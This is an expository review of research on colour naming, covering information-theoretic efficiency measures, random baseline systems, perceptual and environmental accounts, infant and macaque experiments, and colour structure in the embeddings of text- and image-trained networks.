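When β is 1 or less, the best system conveys nothing, because accuracy cannot exceed complexity. As β rises above 1, more complex systems become worthwhile. For each β, the researchers calculated the system with the lowest F on the full grid of 330 chips and plotted its accuracy against its complexity. The resulting curve is the theoretical limit on accuracy at each level of complexity.

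Efficiency loss, ε, measures how far a real system falls short of this limit. If F\* is the lowest F possible at a given β, then

ε = the minimum over β of (F − F\*) / β.

Taking the minimum means judging each language by the trade-off that suits it best, so a language with three terms is not penalized for having fewer than eleven. Dividing by β converts the gap into bits of accuracy. If we treat the halves as the best system in the example, the alternating words have an efficiency loss of about 0.45 bits, which is the difference between the two accuracies because the complexities are equal.

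### Comparing two maps

Low efficiency loss does not guarantee that a system looks like the optimal one. To compare two systems directly, researchers use the normalized information distance (NID). For two ways of dividing the same items, X and Y,

NID = 1 − I(X;Y) / max(H(X), H(Y)),

where H is the uncertainty about which category an item belongs to. The distance is 0 when the divisions are identical and 1 when knowing an item's category in one reveals nothing about its category in the other. The words themselves do not matter, so English and a language with completely different sounds can have a distance of 0.

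Suppose one language has one word for colors 1 and 2 and another for colors 3 and 4, while a second language has one word for color 1 and another for the other three. The uncertainties are 1 bit and about 0.81 bits. The two systems together separate color 1 (probability 1/4), color 2 (1/4), and colors 3 and 4 (1/2), so their joint uncertainty is 1.5 bits and they share 1 + 0.81 − 1.5 = 0.31 bits. The NID is 1 − 0.31/1, or about 0.69. This is high for a disagreement about one color because that color is a quarter of the example, and a single chip on the real grid has much less effect.

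Real speakers do not all give a chip the same name, so Zaslavsky and colleagues used a generalized version, gNID, that works with probabilities.

### How close languages come to the limit

The researchers tested the 110 languages of the WCS and American English. For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the limit and compared its categories with those of the optimal system at that β. The average efficiency loss was 0.18 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The average gNID between a language and its matching optimal system also happened to be 0.18. English lay near the limit too, so the result is not limited to small, non-industrialized societies.

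The test could be circular, because the researchers inferred how often each color comes up from the same kind of data they wanted to explain. To guard against this, they divided the languages into five groups, inferred the probabilities from four and tested the model on the fifth, repeating the process until each group had been tested. The averages above come from these held-out languages. Choosing β separately for each language also gives the model some freedom. When the researchers instead required the optimal system to have the same complexity as the language, the efficiency loss stayed at 0.18 and the gNID rose only to 0.21.

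They also ran a rival model that kept everything else, including the Gaussian beliefs, but measured complexity by the number of common color terms. Languages now fell short by 0.70 bits on average, and their gNID from the best systems was 0.47. The likely reason is that sharpening a boundary adds no complexity when complexity is a word count. A speaker who always uses the same word for a borderline shade has as many words as one who wavers between two. The best system under this measure therefore has sharp boundaries, and real languages, whose boundaries are blurrier, look inefficient by comparison.

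In the IB model, a little inconsistency near a boundary between color words can be efficient. In the earlier example of two words that split the row into halves, if the speaker uses the wrong word for colors 2 and 3 one time in a hundred, complexity falls by 0.040 bits and accuracy by only 0.017. At β = 2, the reduction in complexity slightly outweighs the loss of accuracy. *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) reports that the optimal systems on the full grid have soft boundaries and often leave large regions without a consistent name. People's color naming has both features, and the 2007 score could not have predicted either. The model does not explain why speakers of some languages leave many chips with no name, because its encoder always supplies a word.

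The rotation test gives a clearer result with efficiency loss than with most other measures. Imel and Zaslavsky report that 93% of the WCS languages are more efficient than all 39 of their rotated versions, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

They ran this test to compare efficiency with a simpler explanation, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's view that natural categories are convex. WCS categories are very nearly convex, but only 13% of the languages are more convex than all their shifted versions. They also built 971,525 perfectly convex systems by choosing a few chips as centers and assigning every other chip to the nearest center, deliberately searching for centers that made the system inaccurate. Many of these systems were very inefficient and looked nothing like a human language. The optimal IB systems are mostly convex even though nothing required them to be. Convexity therefore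 seems to be largely a by-product of efficiency in color naming, though it need not be in other domains. For example, a hiker might have words only for "straight" (forward or back) and "turn" (left or right). These categories are not convex, but they could be the most efficient ones available.

### From few terms to many

Berlin and Kay's 1969 sequence summarized what they had observed, whereas the IB model derives a sequence from the trade-off. As β rises from 1, the optimal system gains categories at particular values of β. In the four-color example, if each color always gets the same word, a single word is best until β reaches about 1.32. One word for each half is then best until about 2.42, after which a separate word for each color is best. New categories also appear at particular values of β on the full grid, and Zaslavsky and colleagues call these changes structural phase transitions.

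They argue that the path captures the main ideas of Berlin and Kay's theory. It also has something in common with the accounts of Levinson and Robert MacLaury, in which color categories develop more gradually. A category can grow stronger and its boundaries can shift without a new word becoming established. One adjustable number accounts for much of the difference between languages with few color terms and languages with many.

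However, nothing in the model makes β rise over time, so the path does not by itself explain why languages tend to add color terms. A single path is also hard to reconcile with the later versions of the sequence, which allow several systems with the same number of terms. The model can accommodate these alternatives only as systems that are close to the limit but not on it.

The path also fails to match the WCS at three terms, where the optimal system is qualitatively different from the recorded ones, as the 2018 researchers noted. Three categories is also where Jraissati and Douven found two quite different systems with almost the same score, which suggests that the choice is close.

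### Efficient systems that do not look human

The main objection is that efficiency is too easy to achieve. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) raised this objection in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* by constructing color naming systems at random. Regier had helped develop both the 2007 score and the IB account.

To make a system, they chose between three and ten chips at random from the grid and treated each as the center of a category. The probability of using word w for a chip c then fell with the squared CIELAB distance between the chip and the word's center:

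q(w|c) ∝ exp(−η × distance(c, center of w)²)

A larger η gives sharper boundaries. The researchers drew η at random between 0.001 and 0.005 for each system. They kept only systems with a complexity between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, the range of the WCS languages, and collected 100 for each number of categories, or 800 in all. They chose the centers without using any information about where human categories lie.

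All 800 systems were highly efficient. Their median efficiency loss was 0.09 bits, and as a group they were more efficient than the human languages. The researchers then measured the gNID between each random system and the WCS language it most resembled. For 38% of the systems, the distance was at least 0.29, a level at which the maps look clearly different. These dissimilar systems were also more efficient than the human ones, and if anything slightly more efficient than the random systems that did resemble a language.

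The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the researchers took the cutoff of 0.29 from three pairs of maps they had picked as illustrations, and a stricter or looser cutoff would change the figure. But the existence of several hundred such systems does not depend on the exact cutoff.

If a tester maps a network's color words and finds an efficiency loss of 0.09 bits, the tester can rule out scattered or arbitrary categories. But this result is little evidence that the network divides colors where people do, since a system with randomly chosen centers would typically score just as well. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks that became about as efficient as human languages, but Carlsson and colleagues point out that the networks' categories did not always resemble human ones.

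Although 38% of the random systems were unlike any of the 110 languages in the survey, the other 62% were fairly close to at least one. With that many languages, a system has many chances to match one by luck. A resemblance between a machine's color categories and those of some language therefore doesn't show very much, unless the machine produces such resemblances more reliably than random centers would.

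### How defenders can answer

The IB account predicts that a language will have a low efficiency loss and that its categories will resemble those of the matching optimal system. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) sets out the same two predictions for other kinds of words. The random systems show that the first prediction is easy to satisfy, but they do not weaken the evidence for the second, which is an average gNID of 0.18. That is well below the level at which Carlsson and colleagues count two systems as different. Anyone testing whether a machine's categories are human-like should report both measures.

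Defenders can also say that the random systems are only partly random, because their categories had a nearly ideal shape from the start. In an optimal IB system, the probability of a word falls off exponentially with the mismatch between the speaker's belief and the listener's. For two Gaussian beliefs of equal width, this mismatch is proportional to the squared distance between their centers. Carlsson and colleagues chose the centers at random but used a formula with nearly the same form. Human languages are among the tiny fraction of possible naming systems for 330 chips that have compact, softly bounded categories. Efficiency explains why they have such categories, even if it does not explain which of these systems people use.

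The random systems beat the human ones, but that is probably the least worrying part of the objection. A formula generates perfectly regular categories, while the survey's maps average the answers of about two dozen people who made mistakes and did not all use the same system. Averaging their answers is likely to make a language look less efficient than any one of its speakers.

In the rotation test, nearly every language is more efficient than its shifted copies, so position must matter. This is compatible with random centers doing very well, because the two findings involve different comparisons. Shifting a human system keeps widths and arrangements that suit its original position and moves them somewhere they suit less well. A random system has its own arrangement, which may suit its own position. Many combinations of arrangement and position can be efficient, and Carlsson and colleagues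 note that the IB problem is of a kind that generally has many near-optimal solutions. The 93% figure shows that human languages sit at or near one of these good combinations, but not that the others are worse.

Something must therefore steer languages toward particular efficient systems, perhaps the way people learn and pass on words. In their work on language models, Imel and Zaslavsky describe an experiment in which people learned made-up color words from one another in chains. The systems began as random and became highly efficient and similar to those of the WCS. Carlsson and colleagues simulated learning and communication with neural networks, and these simulations also moved toward human-like systems. With three terms, the simulations more often reached the kind of system people use than the theoretically optimal kind.

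## Whether color categories come from the world, the eye or language

Many different color naming systems would be efficient, yet unrelated languages keep settling on a similar few. The information bottleneck (IB) model cannot fully explain this because it takes as given how similar any two colors look to people and how often each color comes up, and it assumes that the speaker and the listener already use the same words.

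A machine can lack any of these. It may never have encountered a natural scene, its sensors may be unlike human cones, or it may have nobody to communicate with. If human color categories depend on what the machine lacks, it should form different categories or none.

### Clustering the colors of photographs

Natural scenes contain some colors far more often than others. In *Computing color categories* (2000), Yendrikhovskij proposed that color categories come from this unevenness. The model places the colors of natural images in CIELUV, a color space related to CIELAB, and groups them with k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns every color to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its colors. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

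*On colour categorization of nature* applies the idea to 630 natural images and describes categorization as a trade-off between representing colors accurately and keeping the system simple. This is an early form of the compression theory. Yendrikhovskij's model is meant to predict where the categories lie, how many there are and in what order they appear.

However, the account does not isolate the world's contribution, because CIELUV, like CIELAB, is based on human vision. K-means also produces compact categories from almost any set of colors, so their compactness is not evidence for the account. A more distinctive prediction is that the categories should change with the scenery. A machine given only desert scenes, or given every color equally often, should place its boundaries differently from one given ordinary landscapes.

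### How surfaces reflect light

Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, looked for the source of color categories in the way surfaces behave when the light changes. Light that enters the eye directly produces three cone signals, and the same light reflected from a surface produces three different ones. The surface acts as a rule that turns the first set of numbers into the second, approximately by multiplying them by a three-by-three matrix, A:

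(L, M, S) after reflection = A × (L, M, S) before reflection

As the light changes, the cone signals from most surfaces vary in three dimensions. The signals from a few surfaces vary almost entirely within a plane or along a line. Mathematicians use the term "singular" for a matrix that reduces dimensions in this way. A vivid red surface, for example, reflects little except long-wavelength light, so all its cone signals depend mainly on how much of that light is available.

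*What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* (Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan, 2015) illustrates this with Munsell chips. The signals from a red, a green and a blue chip vary almost along a line, those from a yellow chip within a plane, and those from a light turquoise chip in all three dimensions. The most singular chips were nearly the same ones that WCS speakers most often chose as focal colors. These colors might serve as anchors because their signals change more predictably when, for example, someone carries an object from shade into sunlight.

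Witzel and colleagues then varied the lights, sensors and surfaces one at a time. The match with focal colors held across a wide range of lights and sensors, including sensors fundamentally different from human cones. But it depended on the reflectance of the surfaces, the share of light they reflect at each wavelength. A robot with unfamiliar sensors might therefore single out much the same reds and yellows as people do, provided it observed real surfaces under changing light. A program that receives one fixed color code per chip could not observe how the light from each chip changes.

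This is the strongest suggestion so far that a very different observer could find human focal colors in the world. Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, object that the measure of singularity is faulty, that its empirical meaning is unclear and that the comparison with the WCS lacks quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan (2008) rejected these criticisms in *Reply to Johnson and Wright*. The account is also limited by its dependence on reflectance. Two surfaces can look the same in one light and still reflect different wavelengths, so the account requires the red things people encounter to reflect light much as the red chip does. Even if it explains the focal colors, it does not predict where red ends and orange begins.

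### Which colors people need to talk about

People do not talk about all colors equally often. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, argued that this shapes color naming. They measured how well a language communicates each color with a quantity called surprisal:

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log₂ [1 / P(c|w)]

The sum runs over the words w that speakers use for chip c, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears w assigns to that chip. Lower surprisal means more precise communication. Suppose everyone uses one word for exactly 10 chips and another for exactly 20. If all chips are equally likely, each chip in the first group has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and each chip in the second has 4.3.

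Gibson and colleagues asked speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane' to name 80 color chips. The average surprisal was 3.80 bits in English, 3.86 in Spanish and 4.88 in Tsimane', whose speakers agreed much less about names. In all three languages, warm colors such as red and yellow had lower surprisal than blues and greens. The same pattern held across the languages of the World Color Survey (WCS).

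The researchers then examined 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. The objects tended to be warm-colored and the backgrounds cool, so the researchers concluded that languages have more precise words for warm colors because people have more reason to mention them. They also showed people pairs of objects that differed only in color, such as a ripe and an unripe banana, and asked for the name of each. Tsimane' speakers used color words much less than English speakers, but they used them more for manufactured objects such as cups and combs than for fruit and vegetables. This fits the idea that color words become more useful when a society makes many otherwise identical things in different colors.

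Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the causation might be reversed, and that fruits may have evolved warm colors because those colors already stood out to the primates that spread their seeds. Gibson told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that he hoped to study languages from snowy and desert regions, where the backgrounds differ.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) showed in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* that languages can communicate warm colors more precisely than cool ones even without a difference in communicative need. They replaced each language with an artificial one that had the same number of categories, made by running k-means on the 80 chips in CIELAB. These artificial languages also communicated warm colors more precisely. When the researchers weighted colors by how often they appear in objects, the correlation between average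 surprisal in the artificial languages and in the real ones was 0.73. The colors common in objects also tended to be those farthest from grey, so the structure of color space might explain both of Gibson and colleagues' findings.

Zaslavsky and colleagues nevertheless found other evidence for need. If a set of words conveys as much information as it possibly can, the need for each color, p(c), has to satisfy

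p(c) ∝ 2^(−S(c)).

A color with one more bit of surprisal should then come up half as often. The need distribution that Gibson and colleagues had estimated from photographs fitted this relation well in real languages, with a correlation of 0.83. A need distribution inferred from the artificial, purely perceptual languages fitted poorly, with a correlation of 0.32. Calculating S(c) already requires p(c), which produces some of the correlation, but this applies to both distributions and cannot explain the gap between them.

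Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, estimated how often speakers need to refer to each color, separately for each of 130 languages. They assumed that a word's focal color is the average of the colors speakers use it for, weighted by how often each color comes up, so the focal color lies closer to the colors needed more often. Many distributions of need could produce the observed focal colors, and their algorithm chooses the most even one.

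On average, the estimated need for the most needed colors, such as bright yellows and reds, was 36 times that for the least needed, such as blue-green pastels and browns. The researchers compared these estimates with the measured colors of fruit that primates eat in a Ugandan rainforest. Ripe fruit tended to have high-need colors and unripe fruit low-need ones.

The estimates used only focal colors, so the researchers could test them on the separate naming data. The estimated needs predicted the naming maps better than assuming equal need for all colors did for 84% of the 110 WCS languages. They also helped explain why the Brazilian language Karajá puts yellow, green and blue in one category. Needs were slightly more similar between languages spoken close together or in the same type of natural environment, but sharing a language family made no significant difference.

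These results support a role for need, but nobody counted how often the speakers mentioned each color. The model counts whatever moves the focal colors to their observed positions as need, which could include other influences, such as habits a community has inherited. The three studies also differ on how much is left for need to explain. Gibson and colleagues presented need as an alternative to perceptual salience, whereas Zaslavsky and colleagues think the two work together and estimate one set of needs for all languages. Twomey and colleagues find that a typical language's needs differ from the average almost as much as the average differs from equal need for every color.

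A machine that encounters all 330 color chips equally often lacks human priorities among colors, so on Twomey and colleagues' account its categories should match those of most languages less well. Photographs can supply some of these priorities indirectly, because people tend to photograph things that interest them.

### Infants and pigeons

If the visual system supplies the categories, they should appear before people learn color words. Alice Skelton and colleagues tested this with infants in 2017. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a reanalysis of the data, describes the method. The researchers showed infants aged four to six months one hue over eight trials and then introduced a new one. Infants tend to look longer at things they find new, so a longer look suggests that they noticed a change of category. Separate groups of infants saw 13 pairs of hues.

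Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* reports that infants grouped hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The boundaries seem to be related to the early stages of color vision, which compare L cones with M cones, and S cones with both. ZME Science reports that four of the infants' boundaries matched the extremes of the resulting signals. *Color categorization in infants* (Maule and Franklin, 2019) suggests that adults' color words may form around such early breaks in color perception.

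In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) showed infants of five to seven months displays that alternated either between green and blue or between two greens. The colors in one pair were as far apart in CIELAB as those in the other. Blood oxygen rose in areas toward the sides and back of the brain only when the display alternated between green and blue.

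These results make it unlikely that categorical responses to color begin with learning color words. They do not show that people are born with the categories, since the infants had already spent months among objects that adults had chosen and colored, and the infants in Skelton's study all came from one culture. The border between green and blue is also an awkward test case because it coincides with one of the cone comparisons, and category effects there often disappear when experimenters make all the steps in hue equally easy to see. Equal distances in CIELAB make the steps only approximately equal in this sense.

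Experiments with animals avoid the influence of language and parents. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic study in which researchers trained pigeons to match colors to one of three samples. They then introduced new colors and recorded where along the spectrum the birds switched from one sample to another. When they repeated the experiment with different training colors, the switches occurred in nearly the same places. The researchers concluded that pigeons perceive color in categories. But pigeons' eyes differ from ours, so stable category borders in pigeons are not evidence that human color borders exist in the world for any animal to find.

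Monkeys are a better comparison, but early results conflicted. A 1979 experiment reported human-like color categories in macaques. *Cross-species Assessment of the Linguistic Origins of Color Categories* (Davidoff and Fagot, 2010) later challenged that result because the experiment's comparisons between categories were much easier than those within them. Another study found a border between green and blue in humans but not in baboons, although it tested only a small range of colors.

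### The macaque experiment

In *The origin of color categories* (2024), Garside, Chang and colleagues tested four macaques, whose cones and early color processing are very similar to ours, on the whole hue circle. They used 64 hues of equal lightness and saturation, evenly spaced in CIELUV. On each trial, a monkey saw a colored disc for three-quarters of a second, then a grey screen for slightly less than a second, and then four discs, one of which matched the first exactly. The monkey chose a disc by looking at it and was rewarded only for choosing the match. The animals completed 209,456 trials.

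If an animal has a category centered on a particular green, it should tend to remember nearby hues as closer to that green than they were, so its errors should lean toward that green from both sides. A standard analysis found that errors leaned this way toward two hues, a peach and a teal, and all four animals showed signs of both.

However, errors can also lean toward a point because the experimenters' color space is uneven. If the 64 hues look more alike around teal than elsewhere, a monkey has more near matches there to pick by mistake. Garside and colleagues simulated both situations, and the standard analysis gave the same result for each.

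They separated the two explanations by looking at which color the monkeys mistook for which. If there is a true category, a monkey should mistake a hue farther from the category's center for a neighboring hue closer to it more often than the reverse. If the two hues merely look unusually similar, the mistakes should be equally common in both directions.

The researchers built a model of each explanation. Both predict the monkey's choice from how similar the original color is to each of the four options, with some random noise. In the category model, the color that seems most similar can differ from the true match, by a separate amount for each of the 64 hues. In the uneven-space model, the true match always seems most similar, but the distance between each pair of neighboring hues can vary. Each model has 66 adjustable numbers, so neither has an advantage from extra flexibility. The researchers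 also built a simpler model that allows no bias.

The table gives the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for complexity. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Data | No bias | Categories | Uneven color space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four macaques together | 199,416 | 198,616 | 197,402 |
| The macaque with a pea-green category | 97,200 | 96,962 | 95,853 |
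| Human participants | 76,577 | 76,191 | 76,912 |

A model with an uneven color space explained the macaques' shared errors best, and it outperformed the category model in all 100 repetitions with resampled data. Garside and colleagues therefore concluded that the monkeys had no color categories in common.

One monkey showed a third point of attraction, at pea green, and its mistakes around that color were lopsided, as they would be if the monkey had a true category there. The researchers interpret this as a private category and as evidence that an animal can form color categories without language. However, the finding comes from one animal, and even for this monkey, uneven color space was the best single explanation of the data as a whole. The evidence for the private category is therefore limited to the pattern around pea green.

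The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people matched colors on a continuous ring. The category model did best on these data, although the researchers think both mechanisms were involved. People's errors clustered around pink, orange, green and blue. Red and yellow may be missing because the stimuli were equal in lightness and saturation, and such colors include no good example of either.

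The most serious difficulty is that the humans and monkeys did slightly different tasks. The monkeys learned after every choice whether they had been right, and tens of thousands of rewards for exact matches might have trained away a tendency to rely on categories. Garside and colleagues answer that the monkeys' errors remained strongly biased despite the feedback. But by their own account, most of that bias came from the color space rather than categories. Their better evidence is that the pea-green bias persisted. They also gave 72 people the four-choice version online, without feedback, and found the same four points of attraction, but they had too little data per person to fit the models individually.

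The task may also miss some categories, since it finds only four or five in English speakers, who have eight basic terms for colors other than black, white and grey. The monkeys could share categories that are too weak for the task to detect. Macaques also differ from people in many ways besides language. Garside and colleagues call language a plausible explanation for the difference, and the experiment cannot establish more than that.

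Despite this result, monkeys evidently remember the usual colors of foods they know, without having words for them. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, scanned three macaques while they looked at colored patterns and at grey pictures of familiar foods such as strawberries and bananas. A program trained to distinguish the brain's responses to red, green and yellow patterns could also predict, better than chance, the usual color of a food from the brain's response to its grey picture. An animal can remember the color of a strawberry without treating red as a category whose borders it shares with other animals.

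### Borders that move

Aizenman and colleagues adapted the animal matching task into a virtual-reality game to find out how stable people's color borders are. In the first experiment, twenty people held two virtual swords, one blue and one green, and struck approaching cubes with whichever sword better matched the cube's colored stripe. They made about 55 choices a minute. The border was the hue for which they chose each sword equally often. Another session used pink and purple swords.

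The researchers then shifted the range of hues, for instance by removing a hue at the green end and adding one at the blue end, and changed the swords to match the new ends. A fixed border would have stayed in place, while one that depended only on comparison with the swords would have moved as far as the range did. In all four experiments, the border moved part of the way, even when the hues all belonged to one category.

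Aizenman and colleagues conclude that people making fast matches rely heavily on the range of colors they have just seen, and that color words play a limited role. Because the task asks for the closer match rather than a name, it does not show that people would change what they call green. The finding still weakens the older inference from pigeons, because people certainly have color categories, but their borders were less stable in this kind of task than the pigeons'.

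The researchers are cautious about the macaque result. They accept that human color categories might depend on language, but point out that the categories Garside and colleagues found in people do not match those of the World Color Survey. Matching and naming may use categories differently. Experimenters testing a machine should therefore check whether its category borders move when the range of test colors changes, and should not compare a machine's results on a matching task with people's results on a naming task.

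### Color knowledge without color vision

People blind from birth have language but no experience of color. The philosopher John Locke thought they might learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not understand color. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups reasoned about color in much the same way.

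Blind and sighted people both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a color than two cars. A banana's color comes from the kind of thing it is, and a stop sign's color serves its function, whereas a car works equally well in any color. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations. Conversation apparently conveys general ideas about why things have colors better than it conveys the color of each particular thing.

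A blind person may know that orange is between red and yellow but cannot see which of two chips is orange. That knowledge also depends on other people's sight, because sighted speakers had to sort the colors before anyone could talk about them. A machine that learns only from text is in a similar position, so its agreement with people about color would be inherited from sighted speakers.

### What shared categories seem to require

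A machine seems to need some measure of similarity between colors to form color categories, since without one it has no basis for grouping two reds together and separating a red from a green. The work on surface reflectance suggests that this measure need not come from human eyes, but a machine with a different measure may draw different borders. Human-like vision is also not enough by itself, since macaques have nearly the same color vision as people but showed no shared categories in the best available test.

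The infant results seem to contradict this, since the infants had no color words yet grouped hues in similar ways. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because some of the infants' boundaries may reflect uneven spacing in color perception, which languages later turn into proper categories. Garside and colleagues found that both monkeys' and people's matches tended to lean away from the hues at the extremes of the S-cone signal, and infants' boundaries also follow the cone comparisons. Nobody has yet tested infants with an analysis that can distinguish uneven spacing from proper categories.

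Individuals also need some way to align their categories with one another. Language is the leading candidate, though evidence from only four monkeys can't settle the matter, and another form of coordination might work as well. The colors of natural scenes, and the need to talk about some colors more than others, appear helpful but not necessary. They seem to affect where the categories fall and how precisely people name them, but the artificial languages that Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from color space alone already favored warm colors.

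If this is right, a machine that learns alone may form categories nobody else has, as one macaque apparently did with pea green. Machines that communicate with each other about colors should come to share categories. Whether those categories match human ones would depend on how closely the machines' sense of color similarity, and their reasons for mentioning particular colors, resemble ours.

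## Color structure inside text-trained and image-trained networks

The distance between a neural network's embeddings of two colors measures how similarly the network represents them, even if nobody designed it to compare colors. A network processes its input in a series of steps, called layers, and each layer produces a new embedding. A single network therefore contains many sets of distances between colors, any of which might resemble the human set.

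### Two ways to compare

In the more direct method, representational similarity analysis, a researcher measures the distance between every pair of colors in the network and again in CIELAB, then calculates how well the two sets of distances agree. The usual score is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the distances.

This method adjusts nothing to improve the match, so a high score is hard to get by accident. A low score is harder to interpret because the embedding of "red" reflects much besides color, such as the word's political associations and its use as a common adjective, which also affects the distances. The network might contain good information about color that makes up only a small part of the embedding.

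The other method looks for that part. It fits a linear map, which predicts each CIELAB coordinate from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

L\* ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding and w₁ to wₙ are weights chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The coordinates a\* and b\* have their own weights. Numbers unrelated to color can have a weight of zero.

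The map can be too flexible. Embeddings often have 1,024 numbers, so a researcher with twenty color words has 1,024 weights to adjust for each coordinate and only twenty values to match. Some set of weights will almost always match them perfectly, even if the words were shuffled and "red" was given the coordinates of green. A good fit to those twenty colors is therefore no evidence that the embedding contains color structure, and the map has to predict colors it was not fitted to. Even then, a successful map shows only that color can be read out of the embedding, and the embedding's own distances may still be quite unlike human ones.

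Both methods start from an assumed pairing of the colors in one system with those in the other. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) uses a stricter method that finds the pairing from the distances between colors alone, and applies it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to people with typical and atypical color vision. The method would fail on a perfectly regular color wheel, because turning the wheel leaves every distance the same. It can work only if color space is irregular in similar ways in both systems.

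### Color words in text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether a network trained only on text arranges color words the way people perceive the colors. Their color data came from a study in which 51 speakers of American English freely named the 330 chips. They kept the 18 most common terms and placed each in CIELAB by averaging the positions of the chips people had used it for.

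The researchers tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, all far smaller than current ones. To keep each word's context the same, they put every term into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting embeddings. They measured similarity in CIELAB with the formula from Regier, Kay and Khetarpal's 2007 score.

The two methods gave very different results. The table shows the best layer of two of the models and two simpler systems: fastText, which gives each word one fixed embedding, and counts of which words appear near each color term.

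| System | Correlation of distances | Linear-map score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Best of the word counts | 0.17 | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.24 on this scale means that the model and CIELAB put two distances in the same order about 62% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. The agreement came mainly from broad groupings, with violet near purple and pink and far from olive. The model did not consistently get the order within those groups right.

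The linear-map score is the share of variation in the CIELAB coordinates that the map explains, minus the share it explains after the researchers shuffle the chips' coordinates. They also tested each map on chips left out of the fitting. Neither precaution addresses a problem with the inputs. The researchers gave each chip the average embedding of the words people had used for it. If 30 speakers called a chip green and 21 called it blue, its embedding was a mixture of "green" and "blue" in those proportions. All 330 chip embeddings were therefore mixtures of the same 18 word embeddings. The map only had to find a suitable place in CIELAB for each word, and the speakers' answers then largely determined where each chip fell among those places.

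Eighteen lists of random numbers might therefore have scored nearly as well. Shuffling the chips would not reveal this, because it destroys the speakers' contribution along with the model's. A better control would keep the chips in place and swap the embeddings among the words. If the score stayed high, the arrangement of the embeddings could not be the reason for it.

Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models capture the structure of color space markedly better than word counts do. Their figures support a weaker claim, since fastText does about as well as BERT on distances. They offer more persuasive evidence from four smaller versions of BERT, where the match improved steadily as the models grew. They also found that warm colors matched better than cool ones, and that color terms common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse. One would expect the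 weaker match for these terms if the models pick up color from descriptions of things, because a phrase like "Red Army" doesn't describe anything visibly red.

### Colors that occur together

If word counts contain some of the structure of color space, the reason may be which colors tend to occur together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) builds a general theory on this idea. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. On this view, images and sentences both record the same world, so a network that learns enough from either will arrive at the same distances between the things it represents.

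The argument relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose two colors each make up 10% of the pixels in a set of photographs. By chance, they would form 1% of neighboring pairs. If they actually form 4%, their PMI is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The mutual information used in research on color naming is the average PMI over all pairs.

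Huh and colleagues consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. The best output for a pair depends only on how much more common the pair is than chance would predict, which is what PMI measures. If the network computes its output as the similarity between two embeddings, that similarity will end up equal to the PMI plus a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one description, two images occur together as often as their matching descriptions do, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should learn the same similarities.

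The researchers counted how often pairs of colors appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs of animals and vehicles. Their program treated each color as an arbitrary symbol, so it had no information that one red resembled another. Colors counted as close if they had high pointwise mutual information (PMI), meaning they appeared together more often than chance would predict. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to find the three-dimensional arrangement of points that best reproduced these distances. For language, they applied the same technique to embeddings of 20 color words from two text-trained models. They avoided a linear map because, they say, it "easily overfits with only 20 samples".

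Finally, they rotated, shifted, resized and, if necessary, mirrored each arrangement to line it up with CIELAB. These operations preserve relative distances. The arrangements from the photographs and from both language models looked roughly like CIELAB, with similar hues side by side. The comparison is visual and has no score, so it is hard to say how close the match is.

The result from photographs is striking because no color words were involved, but it still depends on human vision. Neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface, where shading changes gradually, so colors that occur together tend to have similar camera readings, and engineers designed cameras and the sRGB code to reproduce colors for human eyes. A camera with very different filters would record different pixel values, and the same procedure might recover a different color space. The experiment shows that the similarity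 of colors can be learned from how they are distributed in images, if the sensors already divide up light much as our eyes do.

The theory predicts that the photographs and the words will agree, but they would also agree if sighted writers described colors as they saw them.

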